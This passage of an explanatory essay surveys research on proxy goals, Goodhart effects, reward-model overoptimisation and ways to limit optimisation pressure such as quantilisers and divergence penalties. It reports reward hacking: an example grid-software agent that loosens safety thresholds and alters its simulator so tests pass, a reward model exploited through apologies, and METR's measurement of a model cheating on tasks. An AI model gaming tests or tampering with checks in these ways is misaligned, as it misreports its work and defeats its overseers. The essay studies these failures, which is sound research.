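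The first theorem assumes that people regard no outcome as perfect, so every outcome scores below 1. It shows that a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows it to disagree with people's scores on even one outcome. The proof gives the worst outcome a score of 1, as in the railway example, so it becomes the proxy's highest-scoring outcome. A junction with twenty switches has 1,048,576 possible settings, and a mistake about one of them would be enough to make the proxy catastrophic.

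The second theorem covers cases where people do consider some outcomes perfect and use at least three different scores. A catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about every perfect outcome and at least one other. If people gave a perfect 1 to both trains going straight on, the agent would have to be wrong about two of the four outcomes.

This is only partly reassuring, because it depends on a scale that stops at 1. An agent that rates the best outcome 1 can't rate the crash higher, but it can rate the two equally. Then the Boltzmann rule under strong pressure gives a 50% chance of a crash, even though the proxy doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic. If the agent's scale had no upper limit, one misjudged outcome would again be enough.

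The third theorem is about worlds that vary continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The researchers sample states and require the proxy to agree with the human value function, to within some tolerance, on nearly all of them. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can always pass, however small the tolerance and the permitted proportion of failures, so long as neither is zero. Their proxy is the human value function with a thin spike added at its lowest point. If the spike covers a millionth of the states, a thousand random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, but a strong enough optimiser will end up there.

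These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the spiked function as "not particularly natural". To estimate how likely such a proxy is, they would need a probability distribution over the goals that training produces. They suggest one that favours simple goals, but which goals count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

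In practice, an engineer testing a railway junction would check the crash first rather than sample settings at random, and that one check would catch the fault in the table. Deliberately testing the worst outcomes is therefore much better than testing typical ones, provided people can list the worst ones. But even a perfect check of the single worst state does not rule out proxies that lead to states almost as bad.

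### One thing left out

Cross and colleagues trace the use of "fragile" in this debate to Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky argued that human value has many parts, and that losing just one of them could make the future worthless. He imagined a mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of boredom, which would find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. Another would value everything people do except conscious experience, and would fill the universe with discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He claimed that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

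His examples work because the missing part affects the value of everything else. If value were pleasure multiplied by variety, a future with no variety would be worth nothing, however pleasant it was, whereas if the two were added, that future would still have all the value of its pleasure. So we can't tell how much value we would lose by leaving something out without knowing how it combines with the rest.

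In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which people want more of each of several attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The designers give a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the goal ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it a little further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

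Suppose the robot has 100 units to divide between two goods, and its goal includes only one of them. The table compares two possible true goals, one that adds the square roots of the amounts and one that adds their natural logarithms.

| Units left for the ignored good | Square-root total | Logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.000001 | 10.0 | −9.2 |
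| 0 | 10 | No lower limit |

An even split is best for both goals. With square roots, people lose 29% of the total when the robot takes everything, which is serious but leaves them with a good deal. With logarithms, the loss has no limit. The robot's goal omits the same good in both cases, and the robot uses the units the same way. The cases differ only in how much it matters to have at least a little of the omitted good.

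Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which optimising any goal that leaves something out can cause an arbitrarily large loss, provided an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for any level of value, the set of feasible states that are at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes the result either impossible or bad. The condition holds, for example, if people care less and less about each attribute, relative to the resources needed to increase it, as they get more of it.

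In one example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but its system optimises only revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first, so the early results may look good, but it then levels off and falls. Something similar happens whichever two of the four attributes the company chooses. This is the Goodhart effect, the weakening of the link between a proxy and what it stands for once the proxy is optimised.

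Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe some ways to avoid this problem. If the robot has to keep every unmentioned attribute at its present level, optimising a suitable proxy can only make people better off. Suppose people now have 60 units of one good and 20 of the other, with 20 units unused. The robot can use the spare units to raise the first good to 80 but has to leave the second at 20, so the sum of the square roots rises from 12.2 to 13.4. People can also keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Without the assumption that the robot wastes nothing, people get the best available guarantee by switching it off at once.

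### What Neth objects to

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth thinks that the condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that optimising the proxy makes things worse overall. In his example, true value is happiness plus beauty, neither can fall below zero, and the possible states are those in which 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20. The robot maximises happiness alone and ends with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. The theorem's condition holds whether people began with 3 of each, so that their total falls from 6 to 4.25, or with 2 of each, so that it rises from 4 to 4.25.

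The condition is too strong because it excludes any true goal with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth points out that optimising a proxy can do harm even when there is such a limit. In the square-root example, the total can't fall below zero, but people still lose 29% of it.

He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that at least one ignored attribute is above its minimum in every optimal feasible state. If this holds, the robot will never reach an optimal state. Actual Balance requires that some ignored attribute is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the current state. If this holds, optimising the proxy for long enough is worse than doing nothing.

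Actual Balance is the more useful of the two to an analyst, because it suggests a question that people can often answer without writing down their true goal. The hospital, for instance, could ask whether it would exchange its present service for one with no waiting and the worst possible treatment. It would surely refuse, so if its system's goal leaves out the quality of treatment, the hospital should expect strong optimisation to do harm eventually. Neth's results are about the long run, however, and don't predict when the harm will begin.

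Neth keeps Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that reducing any ignored attribute frees resources for something the robot wants. That assumption is often false. A factory robot that cares only about output has no reason to let the machines rust, because rusty machines make less. Things that people value may survive for the same reason, as long as they help increase the proxy. But a stronger optimiser may find a substitute that uses fewer resources, as a factory owner who once needed healthy workers might buy machines instead.

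Neth also has doubts about the proposed remedies. Updating the proxy requires measuring how much each attribute matters in the current state, and holding the others constant requires measuring those too. People who could do all this would have little need for a proxy. This is a good objection to any guarantee that the remedies will reach the best possible state, but Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time can still help.

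### Everything included, with the wrong weights

Designers who listed everything people care about could still get the relative importance wrong. In a further theorem, Cross and colleagues consider an agent that wants more of every attribute people want more of, but trades them off at different rates. They assume that only a limited range of combinations is possible. Such an agent always ends on the frontier, where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. They prove that some such goal lowers human value to a given level or below if and only if the frontier contains a state that people rate that low.

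Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One frontier state has the maximum number of meals and no satisfaction, and some goal that gives positive weight to both would lead the agent to that state. The theorem implies total catastrophe only if a frontier state is also the worst of all possible states, which Cross and colleagues think would be unusual.

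For people with square-root utility, the worst state on the frontier gives all 100 units to a single good, for a total of 10. So wrong weights can do as much harm as leaving a good out. But if the agent also uses square roots and its only error is to count the first good double, it divides the units 80 to 20, and the total is 13.4 instead of 14.1, only about 5% less.

The result is very different if the agent's goal has no diminishing returns. An agent that maximises 1.01 times the first good plus the second will put all 100 units into the first, because each unit there scores slightly more. A 1% error in the weight then reduces the value by 29%. Thorstad's example of a mild error was a system that slightly overvalues green tea. Whether that leads to a little too much tea or to nothing but tea depends less on how much the system overvalues tea than on whether each extra cup adds less to its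 score.

### How much information would a safe goal need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure the error by the information the designers have failed to supply. Their results are about fixed goals that score outcomes rather than actions. In one example, an agent manages the software for an electricity grid and aims for few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, and it alters the simulator so the tests still pass. Even if the designers patched these two tricks, there would be too many others to list.

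Marklund and colleagues ask how many bits about the true goal the proxy has to contain if the agent's performance is to stay above a safety threshold V. Their answer depends on two other numbers. One is q, a baseline that is close to the true value people would get from an agent pursuing a randomly chosen goal (they add half a standard deviation to allow for luck). The other is p, the attainability of an outcome, meaning the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about that exact outcome if it tried. They use the highest p of any outcome. Theorem 1 states that

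bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

The expression in brackets grows as safe outcomes become harder to find by chance. It includes the factor 1/p because any one safe outcome the designers identify will probably be impossible, so they need something like a list of alternatives. With an attainability of one in a million, they would expect to go through about a million of them.

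Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would be prohibitive in realistic cases. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the bracketed term in the formula is 2.33 bits.

| Attainability | Baseline | Bits required | Equivalent file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 2.3 million | 0.3 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 9 million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | 2.3 trillion | 290 gigabytes |
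| 1 in a billion billion | 0.01 | 2.3 billion billion | 290,000 terabytes |

The first two files are small enough to email. Designers often store a learned goal in a neural network, and a network with ten billion parameters of 16 bits each can hold up to 160 billion bits, which is enough for the first two rows but not the third. Making the baseline ten thousand times smaller only multiplies the requirement by about four, because the baseline appears inside a logarithm. So the bound is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or attainability is far below one in a million. Because it is a lower bound, a goal that meets it may still be unsafe.

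Marklund and colleagues get their large figure by supposing that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome for a coding agent, such as a complete record of future requests and logs. A list of millions or billions of outcomes would then be far too long. But the bracket grows with the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description of one. If half of all possible records were safe, about one bit would be enough. Most details in a terabyte of logs don't affect anyone's safety, so the designers needn't specify them. The requirement could still be large, since nearly every random terabyte is gibberish, but any claim about its size needs an argument.

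Theorem 1 also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Learning that a train crash on Monday is bad would then reveal nothing about a crash on Tuesday, so designers would have to specify each case separately. Real preferences don't work this way, and learning from examples works only because similar cases tend to have similar values. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and in Theorem 2 they sort outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of being able to reach any outcome in the group.

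They doubt that this helps much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If every outcome in a group is attainable in exactly the same circumstances, the group is no easier to attain than any one of its members. But it seems doubtful that the outcomes in a large group would all depend on the same circumstances. An exact timetable of the day's train movements, correct to the second, may have a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, but "no crashes today" is attainable on almost any day. If a group contained ten million outcomes, each independently having a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, at least one would be attainable more than 99.99% of the time. With p close to 1, the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3 bits.

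The theorems make a further independence assumption, that what people value is unrelated to what the world makes attainable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give good reasons to think that the world already contains information about human preferences. People have long arranged it to suit themselves, and they still do. Evolution has also fitted their preferences to their surroundings, so they want oxygen and live where it is available. A system that mostly left things as they were would benefit from this information without anyone having to write it down. The theorems don't allow for that, because the designers have to fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

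The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion that almost any fixed goal leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe depends on inputs that nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues also show that a proxy too poor for a very capable agent can be useful to a weaker one, so the outcome depends on how strongly the agent optimises as well as on its goal.

### Do learned goals go wrong more mildly?

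Katja Grace, who wrote a well-known critique of the case for AI catastrophe, doubts that value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests. She compares it to the human face. A face built from a written description that left out one feature could look monstrous, but programs that learn from photographs generate convincing faces with no features missing. Learned values might similarly be slightly off everywhere without missing anything essential. She adds that people's values differ, and few of us think a future shaped by somebody else's values would be worthless. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope similarly argue that human values are easy for models to learn, because their training text is full of them.

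This is a strong reply to the idea that designers will write a list and forget an item. Training on a vast amount of human writing exposes a system to many descriptions of boredom. The same point is also evidence about the probability that Cross and colleagues leave open, because it suggests that training tends to produce goals that don't place extreme value on a narrow set of absurd outcomes.

But a program that generates faces produces typical ones rather than searching for the image that scores highest on some measure of being a face. In 2015 Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that classifiers would label with great confidence. They found many that people couldn't recognise as anything, even though the classifiers were accurate on ordinary photographs. Systems in 2026 are much better, but the difference between typical and top-scoring images is still relevant to any optimiser.

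Yudkowsky and Grace mean different things by a small error. For Yudkowsky, an error is small if it takes few words to describe, such as "everything except boredom", and he is right that such an error can lead to the loss of everything we value. For Grace, an error is small if the learned goal is close to human values in the cases people usually encounter. For that to make a powerful optimiser safe, the goal must also be close to human values in the cases the optimiser would choose, as the 2e bound requires. Her comparison with other people's values has the same problem. We know how people behave with ordinary human powers in a world where others can object, but we have much less evidence about what they would choose if they could have anything.

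The hospital can get some evidence of its own by searching for the schedules that score highest under the system's goal, rather than sampling at random, and asking clinicians what they think of them. If the goal overrates something, schedules with a lot of it should appear near the top. The check is limited by the clinicians' judgement, however, and covers only the schedules that the hospital's own search can find. A stronger optimiser may find others that score higher still.

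## Choosing how hard the system may optimise

Designers who can't remove the error in a system's goal can still limit how hard the system searches. The hospital could let its scheduling system pick the best of ten schedules or the best of ten million. The longer search would find a better schedule on average if the goal were perfect, but it may find a worse one with a proxy goal, as in the railway example, where more optimisation pressure made a crash almost certain. How much searching to allow depends on how the proxy goes wrong.

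### Four Goodhart effects

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it in order to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The basketball example below comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the other examples come from Manheim and Garrabrant.

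- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets some tall players who can't play.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- Causal: acting on the proxy changes its connection with the goal. Wind speeds show where to put windmills, but building many windmills slows the wind.
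- Adversarial: somebody with different aims exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was about. The second objection is fair, because height remains a helpful guide for the coach however many players he considers. But the regressional effect is the easiest to calculate and makes a good baseline for the others.

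Weaker optimisation helps with some of these effects more than others. It keeps the wind gauge within its range but does little to stop a teacher from raising pupils' marks by altering them, because that strategy takes hardly any searching to find.

### The best of a thousand options

Suppose the true value of each possible schedule comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is the true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The variances add up to 2, so the proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

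The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average. The best of 1,000 schedules by proxy therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. To find what it is really worth, we can use a formula given by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When the true value and the error are independent, normal and average zero,

expected true value = proxy score × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(error)]

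Here the fraction is one half, so the chosen schedule is worth about 2.3. That is half its score, but much better than the 0 expected from a random schedule. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the fraction would be one tenth, and the chosen schedule would score 10.2 and be worth 1.0. In both cases a longer search improves the expected result.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the regressional effect is the easiest to overcome, since one can correct for it with Bayes' rule, as the formula does. The hospital can use the correction to predict how well a schedule will do, but the correction doesn't change which schedule ranks first unless the proxy measures some schedules more reliably than others.

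The result is very different when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. More exactly, the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If that chance is 1/x² for any x above 1, for example, one schedule in 10,000 has an error above 100. The table compares this proxy with the earlier one.

| Schedules searched | Proxy score, normal error | True value, normal error | Proxy score, heavy-tailed error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
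|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 56 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,770 | 0.003 |

With normal errors, a very high total usually comes from a good schedule with a lucky error. With heavy-tailed errors, it is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from an exceptionally good schedule. The search therefore finds the schedule with the largest error, and that schedule's true value is close to that of one picked at random.

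*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for a class of distributions in which the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the required proxy score rises, the average true value of the options that reach it falls back to the average of all options. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls a Goodhart effect weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. The table shows a weak effect, because searching a million schedules still leaves the hospital no worse off than choosing one at random.

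### Why a limit on drift may not be enough

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. To stop the language model from exploiting errors in the scores, they penalise it for drifting from its starting policy. They usually measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

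where P(x) is the new probability of an answer x, Q(x) is its old probability, and the unit is called a nat. Generating two answers and keeping the one with the higher score, for example, produces a divergence of 0.19 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the scores have a heavy tail. With the tail in the table, a score above a million occurs about once in a trillion answers. Suppose a new policy gives such an answer once in every 100,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. Hardly any of its answers have changed, so its true value has barely risen. By using rarer and higher scores, a policy can raise its average score by any amount while keeping the divergence arbitrarily small.

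The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues prove that developers can then raise the true value as far as they like by relaxing the penalty, provided that value has no upper limit.

The scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, mostly looked close to normally distributed, though one test was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to exploit in this way. A policy that produced the search's best text 1% of the time would drift by about 13 nats and gain only 0.03 points. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Other rewards, such as trading profits, do have heavy tails. Capping the reward prevents unlimited scores, but a trading system with a capped reward has no reason to prefer a large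 loss to a huge one.

Light tails are not sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad options but noisy about middling ones. A judge like this would recognise brilliant essays and terrible ones, but score the rest erratically. An essay that deserves a 6 is so rare that nearly every essay with a score of 6 is a middling one that the judge has overrated. As the required score rises, the average true quality of the essays that meet it falls back to that of an ordinary essay. The errors in this example have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but their size varies with quality.

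A heavy tail can also be harmless. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that choosing the highest-scoring of many answers can keep improving accuracy under heavy-tailed scores, provided that correct answers dominate the tail. So an analyst has to look at both what produces the extreme scores and how common they are.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

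In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens to a language model's true reward as pressure on a proxy increases. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. It compared pairs of answers, and its choices trained smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In one method of optimisation, best-of-n, a language model generated n answers and the proxy picked one. The divergence from the starting policy is then

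D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of D, they found that

true reward = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy, and the starting policy's reward counts as zero. Multiplying out gives ad − bd², whose slope is a − 2bd. The slope is zero at d = a/(2b), so that is the peak, and the reward there is a²/(4b). At d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak, the whole gain has gone.

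The table uses invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25, which put the peak at d = 2.

| Answers to choose from | Divergence in nats | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Going from 10 answers to 147 adds only 0.17 to the reward, so stopping early loses little. Stopping late loses more, but in best-of-n sampling the reward falls slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 well.

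Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself instead of selecting among its answers. The formula for the true reward became d(a − b ln d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave higher peaks. Penalising divergence raised the proxy score for a given amount of divergence but not the true reward, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the settings they used.

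Independent normal errors can't fully explain the fall in true reward, because with such errors alone it would keep rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in reward models depend on the quality of the answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case that shows how this might happen. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the language model produced more and more of them until training collapsed. Unnecessary apologies tend to make answers worse, so the reward model was overrating poor answers.

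### What later work found

Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and did not over-optimise more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions. A grader gave their answers credit for meeting criteria on a list, and a panel of reference graders checked those credits. At all three sizes, about 39% of new credits were wrong at the first check, and this rate rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The reference panel still scored the larger models higher, so greater size improved the answers, but it did not make the grader's mistakes harder to exploit.

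The same study tested a signal for when to stop training. It indicated the best step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and a step 75 too early for the largest. Stopping too early is fairly safe, but three runs are too few to rely on.

A more accurate judge may be worse to optimise against. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to judge creative writing and then used them to train other models to write it. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter reference model on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak in the reference model's ratings.

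In one comparison, the judge and the writer both had 4 billion parameters. The writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 rating points and had fallen to 501 by step 460. At that step, a writer trained by the same kind of judge, but one with no special training in judging, was at 542. The writer trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. Larger judges generally helped, even when they had more parameters than the writer.

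Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The reference model agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of human-written stories, and a limited follow-up with another reference was inconclusive. But the experiment is still a good reason not to choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test, because the writer soon produces stories unlike those in the test.

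Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should drift given the amount of preference data behind its proxy. In their model, possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. The greatest possible gain over the starting policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For instance, let σ be 1, p be one in a thousand and M be 300,000. The logarithm is then 6.4, so the gain can't exceed 3.6, and allowing more than 6.4 nats of divergence doesn't raise this ceiling. With ten times as much data, the useful divergence rises to 8.7 nats and the ceiling to 4.2. Developers should therefore relax the limit only slowly as they collect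 more data.

Aouad and colleagues report that the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern closely fitted their experiments, which used a reference model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. Developers can use the pattern to work out how the limit should grow, but they would need to know p to calculate the limit itself.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, get worse in a similar way as they drift further. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. The survey also reports a finding that a broad class of methods like best-of-n will inevitably improve results at first and then make them worse. The class can't include every case, since improvement can continue when scores are heavy-tailed and dominated by correct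 answers.

All four empirical studies here use other models in place of human judgement, and none trained a model close to the size of frontier systems. They show that over-optimisation also happens in models larger than those of 2022, but they don't show how much optimisation it would take to cause it in a frontier system.

### When a score no longer measures skill

METR's June 2026 measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the problem in a current system. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

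Counting cheated attempts as successes raises the estimate and measures how well the model can get a passing mark. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate and may understate the model's skill, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. The choice changes the estimate more than twentyfold here, though it would hardly matter for a weaker model that rarely cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust. An analyst who needs to know the capability gap should therefore ask for all three numbers and the rule behind each.

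### What Goldilocks' law proves

Marklund and colleagues found that a proxy too poor for a very capable agent can still be useful under limited optimisation pressure, a result they call Goldilocks' law.

Their agent begins with a base, a set of policies that look equally good to someone who knows nothing specific about the environment or the true goal. It then chooses new probabilities for those policies so as to maximise

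λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the base)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent keeps to the base, and a higher λ lets it drift further for the sake of the proxy. Theorem 3 states that, however few bits about the true goal the designers can supply, there is some proxy within that allowance, and some λ above zero, that together give more true value than the base. The only further condition is that the base policies sometimes differ in true value.

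To prove this, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy by adding independent random noise to a small multiple η of the true goal. They can make the proxy as uninformative as they like by shrinking η. As λ first rises from zero, the expected true value grows at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the base policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure must help.

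Suppose there are two base policies, one worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the designers don't know which is which. Choosing at random gives an expected value of 0.5, with a variance of 0.01. If η is 0.1, the true value initially grows by 0.001 per unit of λ.

The theorem doesn't establish where the growth stops or how high the value gets, because the proof uses only the slope at zero. The best level of pressure could be tiny and the gain too small to notice. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that every proxy has a useful level of pressure. In the railway example, the agent's scores and the human scores are slightly negatively correlated over the four outcomes, because the agent scores the crash so highly. The average human value therefore falls immediately, from 0.50 under no pressure to 0.49 at k = 1, so it is best to apply no pressure with that agent.

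Designers have to find the right level of optimisation by measurement. They could increase it in steps, ask people to rate the results at each step, and stop when the ratings begin to fall. This should work for a fault that appears gradually and that people can see, such as too many apologies. It is unsafe if the first sign of trouble could be a crash, and useless if the raters' judgements have the same errors as the proxy.

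### What the designers can specify

Designers have several ways to limit pressure, and their choice depends largely on what they can specify with confidence.

If they know what result would be good enough, they can build a satisficer, a system that accepts any option above a threshold instead of seeking the best one. A low threshold leaves many ordinary options, but a high one puts almost as much pressure on the proxy as maximising does. Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold results could describe a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options. With the heavy-tailed error used earlier, schedules that score above 10 have an average true value of about 0.2, and those that score above 100 average only about 0.02.

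A satisficer may also pick the most extreme option, since that is above the threshold too. If it tries to be as sure as possible of reaching the threshold, it is a maximiser again. A machine told to make at least a hundred paperclips could keep recounting them for ever, because each recount makes it slightly more certain.

If the designers trust the system's current behaviour, they can penalise departures from it or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues treat both as ways of limiting what the agent learns about its environment, and point out that both also limit the value it can produce. The penalty is easy to apply to a language model because its starting policy is available for comparison. But a low divergence from that policy doesn't ensure that the few changed actions are harmless, as the heavy-tailed example showed.

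Impact measures penalise changes to the world instead of changes to the policy. If Mickey's broom lost points for every way the workshop differed from how it would have looked had the broom done nothing, it would lose many points for flooding the floor. The designers then have to decide which differences count and how much, because if every difference counts heavily, the broom scores best by not filling the cauldron. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* develops a measure that penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, so the agent loses points for gaining a great deal of power even if nobody has listed the ways to gain it.

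The comparison with doing nothing can also create odd incentives. A medical system might save a patient and then have an incentive to cancel out the later consequences of her survival, because she would have died without the treatment. To prevent this, the designers would have to mark her survival and everything that properly follows from it as intended. That requires much of the knowledge of human values that the impact measure was supposed to replace.

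Pessimistic agents suit designers who can list plausible models of the world but don't know which is right. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that judges each plan by its worst result under any model it still considers plausible, and that can defer to a human mentor. Suppose the hospital's agent has three models and two plans. The first plan would score 90, 85 and 10 under the three models, and the second would score 60, 62 and 58. The first has the higher average, 61.7 against 60, but the agent chooses the second because its worst score is 58 rather than 10.

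Pessimism counteracts overrating because a strange plan that looks wonderful under one model usually looks bad under another. Cohen and Hutter prove, roughly, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a given kind of event before its mentor does. The proof requires the truth to be among the agent's models, and their ideal agent needs far more computation than any real machine has. With too much pessimism, the agent leaves everything to the mentor, which is safe but not very useful.

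### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes limiting how much more likely each action may become than it is under a base distribution. The designers need to supply this distribution, which could be the range of schedules that competent human schedulers might produce. Cross and colleagues describe a q-quantiliser as selecting an action from the top proportion q of actions. If q is 1%, the system ranks the schedules by the proxy, keeps the top 1%, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

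No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base, because the most the system can do is move all the probability into the top fraction q. This gives

chance of disaster ≤ (chance of disaster in the base) / q

Suppose a human scheduler has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a disastrous schedule, and q is 1%. In the worst case, every disastrous schedule scores in the top 1% on the proxy. The chance of picking one is then 0.000001/0.01, or one in ten thousand. This bound holds however flawed the proxy is, so the designers don't have to know how good it is.

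A penalty on divergence gives no comparable protection. The quantiliser in this example diverges from its base by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A different policy with the same divergence could choose a disastrous schedule about 38% of the time, because divergence is averaged over all the policy's actions, whereas the quantiliser limits the probability of each action separately.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because n samples can make an action at most n times as likely. Picking the best of 100 schedules therefore keeps the chance of disaster to at most about one in ten thousand, while picking the best of 60,000 allows up to about 6%.

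The bound is no better than the estimate of how safe the base is. If human schedulers cause a disaster one time in a hundred, a 1% quantiliser might cause one every time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the hospital would need about three million past schedules without a disaster. People may also be safe only in their usual surroundings, where a colleague can notice a mistake before anyone acts on it. A system that samples human-like actions and carries them out in milliseconds would remove that protection, so the old disaster rate would no longer apply.

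Repeated use increases the risk. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster is small for one schedule, but over 10,000 independent choices it could become a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1% for human schedulers. The hospital could instead apply the quantiliser once, to a plan for the whole period, which would raise the overall risk by a factor of at most 100. But a plan in the top 1% of long-term plans is much weaker than one made up entirely of top-1% daily schedules.

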